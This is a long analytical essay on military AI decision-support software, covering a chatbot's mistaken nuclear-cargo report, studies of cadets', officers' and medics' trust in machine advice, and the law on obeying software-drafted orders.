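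The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's reporting, based on four people familiar with the episode, about a chatbot's mistake in spring 2026. During the war with Iran, a Special Operations Command analyst gave the chatbot classified intercepts and details from a Chinese ship's manifest. It wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write the intelligence report, which spread through the military. Service members were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

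This was a plain error rather than the one-sided search that Moore describes, and people caught it in time by going back to the intelligence behind the report. But a planning program that took the report as an input could have produced a workable plan to board the ship, with the right helicopters and enough fuel, even though there was no reason to board it.

### Planning ammunition and air sorties

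In *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) nevertheless make a good case for using such software more widely. They argue that it could bring the gains the Army claims for Maven to other staff work. Their first example is supplying ammunition to artillery units, which run out of shells sooner when targeting is faster. A resupply plan has to combine a great deal of information. Their second example is planning each day's air sorties, which currently requires 72 hours of lead time. They think software could shorten this cycle and let fewer people run it without lowering quality or giving up human judgement. The tools they propose do not exist yet, so these are untested predictions.

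The ammunition example is convincing, largely because so much of the plan is easy to verify. Someone can radio a battery to check whether it has 200 shells. If the trucks arrive late, everyone knows by evening and can fix the schedule. Mistakes can still kill soldiers whose guns run out of shells, but the software doesn't have to judge who is a fighter. According to the paper, the main obstacle is that much of the data is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Connecting those files would also help human planners.

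Air sorties are a harder case because, despite the paper's title, the cycle includes developing targets and choosing weapons, so speeding it up also leaves less time to notice that a target is wrong. It would be safer to speed up the allocation of tankers and the production of orders first, and use the hours saved to check targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that both uses would bring new risks. They also recommend using the tools in command centres during real operations to build experience and give engineers feedback. That would produce better evidence than a two-week trial in Las Vegas, but it would be wise to start with supplying shells and fuel.

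### What would reach a platoon

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that one function of decision-support systems is to automate the creation of execution orders and their transmission to units. Soldiers might therefore receive a plan that software had drafted, formatted and sent, with an officer's approval somewhere in between. Whether such a message is legally an order is a separate question.

A standard US Army order covers the situation, the mission, how to carry it out, supplies, and command and communications. The format doesn't require the staff to explain how they arrived at the plan.

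| In the order | What the platoon could check | What it would probably not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the ford at 04.30 | The depth, once scouts get there | How old the river data were |
| Expect six enemy soldiers at the farm | Whatever it can see from the near bank | Whether a person or a program made the estimate |
| Artillery fires from 04.20 | That the battery has the same timings, by radio | Whether the guns have other tasks that might take priority |
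| Purpose: open a supply road | That the road exists and where it leads | Which other plans the staff rejected, and why |

The platoon is better placed than the F-16 pilot, who never saw the compound, because it can discover that the ford is flooded or that the farm is full of families and report this before anyone fires. It cannot judge whether crossing in the north was a good idea, but that was also true when people wrote all the plans, and a platoon leader does not need to see 300 alternatives.

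The leader needs to know what the plan depends on. If the ford is flooded and the radio has failed, the obvious alternative is the bridge. Using it would be reasonable if the software chose the ford to save fuel, but disastrous if it chose the ford because of guns near the bridge. An officer who wrote the plan could have given the reason in one line of the order. When software wrote it, someone on the staff has to rerun the program with altered facts to find out which ones change the recommendation, then pass the important ones down. It would also help to save those runs, along with the options on the officer's screen and any later edits, because a second request may produce a different plan.

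## Experiments on whether soldiers trust machine advice

Before an army sends its soldiers orders drafted by software, it should know how often they accept a machine's mistakes and reject its good advice. To measure this, researchers have to give many people the same task and control when the machine is wrong. They have run such experiments with officer cadets, and have also surveyed senior officers and medics. Apart from the medics, they have tested few people from the enlisted ranks, who carry out most orders.

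### Identifying aircraft at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The cadets compared each picture with a guide to three features: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had either seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more. Five of these were easier, with enough visible to find the correct answer, and five were harder because one of the three features was hidden.

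After each answer, an adviser offered its own identification, and the cadet could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for this task or was "still undergoing testing", and whether it was right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, the cadet heard that the team could not get through and received no advice.

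The civilians in the comparison came from an earlier survey that used the same task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, among them the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. The West Point study used only the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

### Cadets trusted a claim of testing

The table shows how often people changed their answer after hearing from each kind of adviser.

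| Adviser | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as civilians. They hardly distinguished between the algorithm and the human analyst, but they switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. That description had almost no effect on the civilians.

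Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of "justified confidence", West Point's aim that a cadet's expectations of a system should match its real accuracy. But the cadets saw no test results, error rates or record of past advice. They read one sentence written by the researchers, and they could not check it. Their response would be sensible if the sentence were honest, because people should listen more to an adviser that has done better in tests. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that cadets looked at the tool's own confidence indicators. That is misleading, because the sentence described the adviser's testing, not its confidence about a particular aircraft.

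The sentence also told cadets nothing about how reliable the adviser was. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, whatever the description, so the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong about as often as the other one. Yet for every 1,000 pieces of advice, cadets changed 85 answers in response to the "extensively tested" adviser and 46 in response to the other. The 39 extra changes were due only to the wording of the description.

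An operator is in much the same position when a unit receives new software and a briefing that it has passed its tests. An operator who responds as the cadets did will do well if the briefing is accurate, but will trust the software too much if the unit is fighting in conditions that the tests didn't cover. An experiment could distinguish trust based on a description from trust based on a record by giving cadets an adviser's actual record and a description that contradicts it, and seeing which they follow.

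The finding that cadets switched less than civilians is more reliable than the rates themselves, because it holds in both sets of figures the study reports. The switching rates in the descriptive statistics are 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about twice those in the main text, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

### Two measures of automation bias

Switching to the algorithm's answer is a mistake only when that answer is wrong, so Kahn and colleagues counted how often people switched to a wrong answer. They used only the easier rounds, because a person could have seen the right answer in those. Cadets made this error in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592).

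These percentages understate the problem because the total they are based on includes rounds in which the algorithm was right and nobody could have made the error. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an algorithm, there should have been about 524 rounds with advice from an algorithm, whether right or wrong, which is close to the study's total of 516.

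A second analysis in the same study uses only the rounds in which the algorithm was wrong. It adjusts for age, sex, accuracy during practice, and people's background in and attitudes to AI. The predicted error rate is 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0 to 21.3%). Both rates are about double the earlier ones, as one would expect after removing the half of the rounds in which the advice was correct.

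A commander would want the second pair of figures, which measure how often people go along with a machine when it is wrong. If a system misidentified 200 aircraft, people like these cadets would accept about 17 of the mistakes, and people like the civilians about 36. These rates are probably a little low, because the study counts people as having correctly rejected bad advice if they wrongly answered "enemy" and kept that answer after the algorithm made the same mistake.

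### Whether cadets rejected good advice 44% of the time

Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. They also conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't seem to make them more willing to take good advice. If that were true, an army would be buying accurate software for soldiers who ignored it almost half the time.

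The figure almost certainly doesn't mean that. The study counts a trial as aversion whenever the algorithm was right and the person didn't switch, which includes trials where a cadet correctly answers "enemy", the algorithm gives the same answer and the cadet keeps it. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly would never change an answer and, because the algorithm is right about half the time, would score about 50% for aversion. Any group that seldom changes its answers will score slightly below 50%, as both groups did.

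The study describes a filter that would have avoided this by keeping only the trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the published totals suggest that the filter wasn't applied to these percentages. Random advice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, however good that person is at the task, so the filter would have left about 262 cadet trials instead of 516.

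The study's count of 229 cases of aversion can be roughly corrected by removing those in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the algorithm. About 258 of the 516 trials would have had correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were in practice, about 199 of those 258 answers already agreed with the advice. Subtracting them leaves about 30 cases, or 6% of all trials, in which a cadet kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. The time limit probably made first answers worse, but even at 60% accuracy the estimate rises only to 74 cases, or 14%.

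The same calculation for civilians gives 19% if they were right as often as during practice (52%), and 13% if they had improved to 65%. Cadets may therefore have been less averse to the algorithm than civilians, or about equally averse. The published percentages are not enough to tell which, but the trial-by-trial data could be. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of a system from confidence in one's first answer, but the trials in which person and algorithm agreed are a bigger problem.

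### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues found that neither a person's background in AI nor their attitude to it predicted whether they followed the algorithm's wrong advice. Of the factors they included, only being at West Point made a clear difference. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on questions about how AI works, and they were more doubtful about it. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people led those who disagreed by about 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by about 7 points. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, which could explain their lower error rate, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause.

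The groups differed in other ways. Civilians were right in 52% of practice rounds, when guessing would have given 50%, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for accuracy in practice, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets were at an American academy and took the test in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took it in 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the task requires no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. They are probably right about the task, but in that time many young people used chatbots and saw them give confident wrong answers, which could have made them more careful about machine advice.

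The experiment also differed from wartime use because each cadet gave an answer before hearing the adviser's. The Patriot crew saw the missile symbol first, and an officer using Lavender started with a name the system had already marked. People are likely to defend an answer they have already given, so the West Point rate could be too low for systems that present their output first.

The study also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information, which makes this error more likely. Cadets could only accept or reject an identification, and in the rounds without advice they could not revise their answer. A short time limit creates some pressure but imitates combat poorly, because nobody believes that a missile is coming at them.

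### Whether knowing more about AI helps

In the original survey in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to strike a balance. On an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, people at the bottom had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an algorithm, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for people at the top. Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets had already moved past the overconfident stage, because they scored well above the point at which reliance peaked.

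If so, a short introduction to AI might make a wary recruit rely on it more, and only a longer course would correct that. This is plausible, and an army could test it cheaply by giving recruits the aircraft task before and after a course.

However, the curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows how often people switched, not how often they were wrong. Half the advice was correct, so people who switched less didn't necessarily judge better. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the 20% rate at the bottom of the index as aversion. By that reasoning, the 16% rate at the top could also be aversion, among people who know enough to be suspicious. The survey also included few real experts, since only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

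Unlike the young civilians in the West Point comparison, the full sample responded to the claim of extensive testing, which raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an algorithm. People switched most often for a human analyst with extensive testing and training. When the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the algorithm to the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider even a partly tested machine less prone to error than a partly trained person. That should worry an army that tries out unfinished software in its units, because warning soldiers that the software is still in testing may not make them cautious enough.

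### What senior officers say they would trust

Senior officers will help decide which of these systems soldiers receive. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and the armed forces draw their generals and admirals from this group. According to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings. Lushenko describes the officers as a convenience sample that doesn't represent the US military.

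He used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe an imaginary product, vary several of its features at random, and estimate how much each feature changes people's ratings. The officers read about a large war against an equally powerful enemy in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. The nine features that varied were the platform, the purpose, the precision, the degree of autonomy, the number of civilians killed, the number of American soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. Each officer rated nine versions from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

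The table gives Lushenko's estimates for the features with the clearest effects, converted to points on that five-point scale.

| Change in the technology | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0 to 2 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.4 |
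| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.3 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.2 |

Trust also rose when the technology saved more soldiers. It did not clearly depend on whether the AI was on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China, Russia or an ally also had it. When Lushenko repeated one scenario at the end of the survey, the officers' answers matched their earlier ones 87% of the time, so they weren't answering at random.

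He is only partly right to present the officers as sceptics. They still rated fully autonomous technology about 3.4 out of 5 on average, slightly above neutral. The average fell to 2.9, just below neutral, for technology that caused the most civilian deaths, which could mean 1,000 to 2,000 people.

Nobody in this survey relied on a machine or lost anything by trusting it. An officer who rates an imprecise system at 2 might still follow it in the middle of the night when headquarters is demanding targets. The officers also read in the scenario how many civilians the technology killed, and this affected their ratings more than anything else. A real operator learns that number after the strike, if at all. Precision is known earlier, but only to people who have seen the test results. The officers, like a user without those results, were responding to a description they could not check.

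The article applies these ratings to advice on strategy and on whether to use force, but the scenario describes something closer to a weapon, with a platform, a purpose such as strikes, and a death toll. Lushenko's earlier commentary on the same survey is about troops working with machines on the battlefield, which fits the questions better. He thinks the officers would apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who disagree could rewrite the scenarios to test this. Until someone does, the survey is weak evidence of whether a general would trust a plan written by software.

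In November 2023, Lushenko gave a version of the survey to nearly 500 cadets of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission. This is compatible with the West Point study, which compared cadets with civilians rather than with senior officers, but it makes it harder to assume that young officers are careful with AI in general.

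### Medics and software that shares their priorities

A medic with several casualties and too few supplies has to decide whom to treat first, and experienced medics may disagree. In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studies whether people will hand such decisions to software that shares their priorities. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme goes beyond decision support and seeks software that can decide without a human in the loop. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the aim as algorithms that match the way trusted humans make decisions in battlefield triage.

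DARPA (2022) planned to give the same medical scenarios to people and several algorithms, including one with knowledge of how a particular kind of person decides. DARPA (2023) assigned the software to Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research, and the evaluation to a third company, CACI.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, contains the main published results with military participants. McVay leads the evaluation team at CACI, but two of the eight researchers on the slides work for Kitware, so the builders also helped present the results. The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reports results for 64.

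The researchers first measured whether each participant, when facing hard choices, favoured members of their own unit, favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, put their own safety first, or kept searching for casualties instead of treating those already found. Participants then saw decisions by several programs, some closer to their own choices than others, and rated how much they trusted each program.

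People trusted a program more if it decided as they did, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The result on delegation looks much stronger, since participants who had to choose between a program matched to them and a standard one picked the matched program 85% of the time.

The comparison offered medics two programs, with no option to make the decision themselves or give it to another medic, so the result doesn't show that they would hand triage to software. A person who would never let a machine choose between two wounded soldiers could still prefer one machine to the other. The slides report that the researchers could predict from the questionnaire how participants would behave in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated patients. The measures therefore seem to capture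 something real about how people make decisions, but this doesn't show whether they would delegate them.

Trust that comes from agreement may not be worth having. A medic who favours their own unit will tend to trust a program that does the same, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first. If people trust software because it agrees with them, they will trust it most when it repeats their own mistakes and less when it disagrees, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

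Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pilot study of 263 civilians with no medical training, recruited online. Participants made triage decisions and then rated their trust in a program that had made either the same choice or the opposite one. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. For example, if half the ratings for a program that disagreed were above a given level, about 65% of the ratings for a program that agreed would be above it.

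The pilot study also tested explanations, which engineers often propose as a way to earn trust. Some participants saw the program's reasons at once, others could open them with a button, and the rest got none. People without explanations gave somewhat lower ratings, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations help most when the person already agrees with the program, but they found no reliable sign of this in their own statistical model. The study measured whether explanations made people trust a program more, but an army would need to know whether they helped people notice that it was wrong.

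DARPA originally intended the second phase to cover mass-casualty events, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) reports that this phase extends the work to cybersecurity instead. To learn whether medics would delegate triage, DARPA still needs to let them choose between the software, a colleague and their own judgement.

### What applies to enlisted personnel

The aircraft identification task resembles enlisted work, but cadets are less representative of the enlisted soldiers who would do it. Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the public by saying that "relatively low-level military personnel" would do this kind of identification, and that they saw no reason for those personnel to perform differently from the public. The West Point study weakens that argument, since cadets did perform differently. An enlisted radar operator might do better than a cadet because identifying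 aircraft is their job, or worse because nobody has taught them how AI fails. Neither the cadets' error rate of 8.3% nor the civilians' 18.2% is a safe estimate for that operator. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The response to a claim of testing is more likely to carry over to enlisted operators. The general public also showed it, though weakly where cadets showed it strongly, so it doesn't seem to depend on a West Point education. Enlisted operators also have fewer ways than officers to check such a claim, so they are unlikely to ignore it altogether. They hear it from their superiors, who may have heard it from the offices that test the software.

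Lushenko's results concern enlisted soldiers only indirectly. They suggest what senior officers might demand before fielding a system, such as high precision and some human control. They don't show how a private would treat the system's output, and a private would not normally know how precise the system is or how it is regulated. In the Moment is the only one of these projects whose participants were mostly combat medics, an enlisted job. Its findings apply directly to such soldiers, but cover only the choice between two programs.

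In all of these studies, people were free to disagree with the machine. A soldier at the end of the chain of command usually receives its output as an order, and experiments on obedience suggest that people act differently under orders. An army could study this inexpensively, since the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. It could give the same task to several hundred enlisted operators, show half of them the software's answer before they looked at the aircraft, and present that answer to some as advice and to others as an instruction. It could also have the software leave some hostile aircraft unflagged, and tell some operators that an unreliable program had passed extensive tests. Comparing the groups would show how much the operators' trust depended on the software's performance and how much on what they had heard about it.

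## The duty to disobey when an algorithm stands behind the order

The cadets at West Point could reject the machine's answer without penalty, but a soldier can go to prison for rejecting an order or for obeying the wrong one. The legal test for telling these cases apart is mostly what the soldier knew and what was obvious. Software doesn't change that test, but it can introduce mistakes that nobody receiving the order could notice.

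### What the law asks of a subordinate

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, an order does not excuse a crime unless the person had a legal duty to obey it, the person did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order is manifestly unlawful if its illegality would be plain to a person of ordinary sense. Canada's military code describes such an order as one that would shock the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person. Article 33 treats any order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so the exception mainly matters for war crimes.

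The United States has not joined the court and applies its own rules, which The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints for lawyers who advise troops. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, obedience to orders is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act 1982, which Walker-Munro quotes in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, gives a similar defence to a person who obeyed an unlawful order but did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unlawful.

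These rules determine whether a soldier who obeyed can escape punishment. Soldiers also have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as part of customary law and therefore binding on every state. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives as examples orders to fire on shipwrecked people or to kill defenceless people who have surrendered.

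The law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is obviously unlawful. The Law of War Manual says that subordinates need not screen orders for questionable points of legality and may assume that a superior issued an order lawfully unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. The Manual for Courts-Martial adds that soldiers who disobey an order to perform a military duty do so at their own peril. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command is punishable by up to five years' confinement, or by death in time of war.

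A military judge decides afterwards whether the order was lawful. If it was unlawful but looked ordinary, a soldier who obeyed has a defence, while one who refused is protected only if the judge also finds it unlawful. In doubtful cases it is therefore safer to obey. Armies have good reason to want this, because few soldiers are lawyers and a unit under fire cannot debate each instruction. But it depends on someone higher in the chain of command having checked the order properly.

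### Germany's wider grounds

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, compare the rules of nine countries and find that Germany's are among the broadest. The German military manual forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. It lists three other grounds for not carrying out an order: it violates the soldier's or someone else's human dignity, it is of no use for military service, or the soldier cannot reasonably be expected to carry it out in the situation. Grimal and Pollard take this to mean that soldiers should consider whether a mission is likely to succeed, but the wording of the last ground seems to be more about what an army can fairly demand of a person.

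Two officers who objected to the Iraq war illustrate the difference. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada of the US Army refused to deploy in 2006 because he thought the war was illegal. American military courts do not let soldiers raise that question as a defence, and he left the army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. A German major refused to work on a NATO information technology project that might have supported the same war. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him, relying on the freedom of conscience in Germany's constitution, and he was allowed to seek other work. The court said that soldiers must think about the orders they obey rather than obey unconditionally.

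Both men objected to a war, not to a particular target, so neither case settles what would happen to an operator who refused to fire at targets chosen by software. But the German ruling suggests that an operator there might argue that his conscience forbids him to kill on the basis of a label nobody will let him check, and that he need not prove the label wrong. An American operator could not rely on this argument, because under the Manual for Courts-Martial, conscience, religion and personal philosophy cannot justify disobeying a lawful order.

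Even the German rule helps only a soldier who already objects. It does nothing for one who has no idea that anything is wrong.

### Whether software can give an order

American military law recognises orders only from people. Its articles on disobedience refer to a command from a superior commissioned officer, an order from a warrant officer or non-commissioned officer, or an order from a member of the armed forces. To convict someone of disobeying a superior officer, a court must find that the accused knew the person giving the order was their superior. Software has no rank, so a message it generates by itself is not an order under these articles. The rules on a superior's liability also presuppose a relationship between individuals, according to the law article *A Weapon is No Subordinate*.

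Grimal and Pollard imagine a fighter aircraft whose software calculates that an attack would be lawful and useful, and tells the pilot to fire. They ask whether this is an order or only a direction, whether the plane should outrank the pilot, and whether a pilot who declines on instinct should face a court martial if people die as a result. They leave these questions open. Under the current American texts, the pilot would not have disobeyed anyone's order.

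That answer may matter less than it seems, because a person can easily turn the software's output into an order. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the form of an order and the way it reaches the soldier are immaterial, as long as the soldier can understand it. An officer who studies a target on a screen, approves it and lets the software send the message has given an order. So has an officer who forwards forty such messages without reading them, since the Manual sets no minimum for how much thought an officer must put into an order.

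A commander can also give the order in advance. For example, a battery commander might tell crews to fire on any rocket launcher the system reports to them before 18.00. No person then chooses the individual targets, but a human order still requires the crews to act on the system's messages. American law covers standing orders in a separate article, and the maximum confinement for disobeying one from a battery commander would usually be six months. The same article punishes neglect of duties, which even a standard operating procedure can impose. A crew could therefore commit an offence by ignoring the system's messages, although the system has no authority to command it.

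It makes sense to presume that an order is lawful if an officer has considered it, because officers usually have more information and better legal advice. If the officer has merely forwarded an algorithm's output, the legal presumption still applies, but that reason for it is gone. The crew cannot tell whether the officer considered the order, because the message looks the same either way.

A soldier could also be worse off if no human gave an order. Article 33 applies to people who obeyed a government or a superior, so someone who fired because of a machine's message alone might not be able to use that defence. He would then have to argue directly that he did not know the target was civilian.

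### A grid square wrongly marked as military

Suppose a rocket crew receives an order to strike a grid square 30 kilometres away within four minutes. The message gives the coordinates and the number of rockets, and describes the target as an "ammunition store". The building is a clinic. Software classed it as a store because lorries unload there at night, and an officer approved the target from a list.

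The crew fires and kills patients. All three conditions in Article 33 seem to hold. The crew had a duty to obey, did not know the order was illegal, and had no reason to find it unusual, because rocket artillery routinely destroys ammunition stores. The mistake is about a fact, not about the law, since the order would have been lawful if the description had been true. The crew had as little chance of discovering the mistake as the sailors who launched the missiles at Minab.

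The order may have been lawful. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, meaning everything practically possible in the circumstances at the time. An officer who made proper checks and was still mistaken may have met this duty. If so, a crew that refused on a hunch could have been right about the building and still guilty of disobeying a lawful order. If the officer checked nothing, the order probably breached the duty to verify, but the crew could not have known that from the message.

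The answer changes as the crew learns more. The table gives a likely reading of the American and Australian rules, though a court might disagree about the cases in the middle.

| What the crew knows besides the order | What the law probably asks of it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Obey |
| Software proposed the target | Obey |
| The software is wrong about one target in ten | Obey |
| The crew's own map shows a clinic in the square | Report this and ask |
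| The officer replies only that the system still shows a store | Unclear |
| A drone shows patients queuing and no sign of military use | Report this, and refuse if the order stands |
| The officer says that it is a working clinic with no military use and to fire anyway | Refuse |

Knowing an algorithm's error rate makes little difference to a soldier's duty to disobey. If one target in ten is actually civilian and the errors are independent, a crew that carries out 20 such orders has an 88% chance of attacking civilians at least once. But the duty applies to each order separately, and the crew would not know that any particular order was unlawful, since each target was probably correct. The error rate is a much better reason for the commander to demand more checks than for the crew to disobey, because the commander sees all 20 targets and can change how the staff select them.

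The clinic on the map is different because it is specific to this target. It should be enough to overcome the presumption that the order is sound, but not to prove the order wrong, since maps go out of date and armies do store ammunition in abandoned clinics. Walker-Munro says that Australian soldiers must seek clarification of an ambiguous order and, if they can't get it, stay within the law of armed conflict. The American rules leave less room to seek clarification, because a soldier must comply immediately unless the order indicates otherwise. But wilful disobedience means intentional defiance, which a crew does not commit by reporting the clinic while it prepares the launcher.

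If the officer replies that a drone filmed soldiers carrying rockets into the building that morning, the crew has a reason to go ahead. If the officer says only that the system still labels the building an ammunition store, the crew has learned nothing new. It still doesn't know that the clinic is in use, so it is hard to say that the law requires the crew to refuse. A passage in the British military's manual, however, extends the duty to gather information to those who execute an attack. On that basis, the crew could at least insist that someone look at the building.

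The drone footage makes refusal much easier to justify, but only because the whole target appears to be civilian. If it instead showed patients queuing next to a real ammunition store, the order's legality would depend on whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage. The crew doesn't know how important the store is. The Law of War Manual limits the duty to refuse when a subordinate is not competent to judge whether someone has broken the rule. The crew should report the patients, but it could rarely say that the order was clearly illegal.

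### Whether subordinates must check for themselves

Walker-Munro, an Australian legal scholar, thinks the duty to disobey requires soldiers to be aware that an unlawful order might come, especially where autonomous systems are involved, and to be willing to ask about it, rather than just wait for an obviously criminal order. He thinks they should learn how these systems interpret information and reach recommendations. He also thinks commanders should make sure that someone has verified the output before they issue an order, for instance by comparing it with observations from the ground, an aircraft or a satellite. He would take account of a soldier's rank and experience and of whether there is an emergency.

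This answer to the problem of the relayed order is attractive because it asks people to supply the judgement that the officer may have left out, but the people with the strongest legal reason to check are often the least able to. The rocket crew has four minutes, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one. Even with an hour, the rocket crew would probably not have the clearance to read the intelligence behind the target. They might ask for a drone, but another unit would have to send it.

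Training does not remove these obstacles. Even if a course taught the crew that the software tends to mistake busy warehouses for ammunition stores, they would still need to see the building to know whether it had done so this time. Walker-Munro compares trust in military systems to trust in an aircraft's autopilot, which passengers accept because it is reliable, not because they understand it. Yet he ends by warning that past reliability does not guarantee future performance. If so, a soldier cannot rely on the system's record and must look at the target, which requires access the soldier may not have.

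His proposal could also leave trained operators with a weaker defence than untrained ones for the same strike, because the Australian defence depends on what a person could reasonably be expected to have known. An operator who has taken a course on the software's typical mistakes could be expected to notice more of them. That is fair if the army also gives trained operators the time and means to act on what they know. Otherwise it penalises soldiers for being well informed and gives them a reason to avoid learning about the software's mistakes.

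Walker-Munro's argument works much better for the staff who prepare orders. An analyst with access to the imagery can open the latest picture of the clinic, and an officer who approves targets can refuse to forward a target without that picture. Walker-Munro does say that checks should come before an order is issued, and that soldiers have more time to question an order that does not involve force. He adds that bad advice can also be fatal when no force is involved, as in a flood rescue.

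A more modest duty seems reasonable for the crew. Its members should know the system's common mistakes, compare the order with what they can already see, and speak up if the two conflict. This takes seconds and needs no secret material, but it would reveal the clinic only if the clinic was on the map.

### The freedom not to fire

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues that a soldier's ability to refuse an order is a safeguard even when the attack would be legal. The law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants but never requires it, so human soldiers can spare someone they could lawfully kill, and sometimes they do.

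Shany and Shereshevsky's best-known example is George Orwell, who had a chance during the Spanish Civil War to shoot an enemy soldier running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. He did not fire, partly because a man in that state looked like a fellow creature and no longer like a "Fascist". An autonomous weapon would have classified the man as a combatant and fired. Shany and Shereshevsky worry that such weapons would always use all the force the law allows. Their case rests on the possibility that a person might choose otherwise, so that nobody's death is completely settled in advance. They don't rest it on compassion, since soldiers can also be cruel.

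The obvious reply is that machines might break the law less often, since they do not panic or want revenge. As a hypothetical illustration, in 1,000 encounters human soldiers might unlawfully kill 50 civilians and spare 20 enemy soldiers, while machines might unlawfully kill ten civilians and spare nobody. Using machines would then save 40 civilians but kill 20 enemy soldiers whom human soldiers would have spared. It would be hard to tell the families of those 40 civilians that preserving soldiers' freedom to choose mattered more than their relatives' lives.

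Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law as well as people or better, and they concede that a dramatic improvement might outweigh their objection. They also accept that engineers might program a machine to show restraint, although they see few signs that states plan to do so. Their argument therefore raises the standard such weapons must meet but does not rule them out. This conclusion seems about right, but nobody has the figures to tell whether any system meets that standard.

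International law leaves soldiers free not to attack, but their own army's law may not. If an officer had ordered Orwell to shoot the man holding up his trousers, and American rules had applied, refusing out of pity would have been an offence. Shany and Shereshevsky note that the choice protected by the law of war belongs to the whole chain of command. An individual soldier has it mainly when nobody has given a specific order. If software sends crews more detailed and more frequent orders, they will have fewer chances to choose not to attack, even if a person still fires every weapon.

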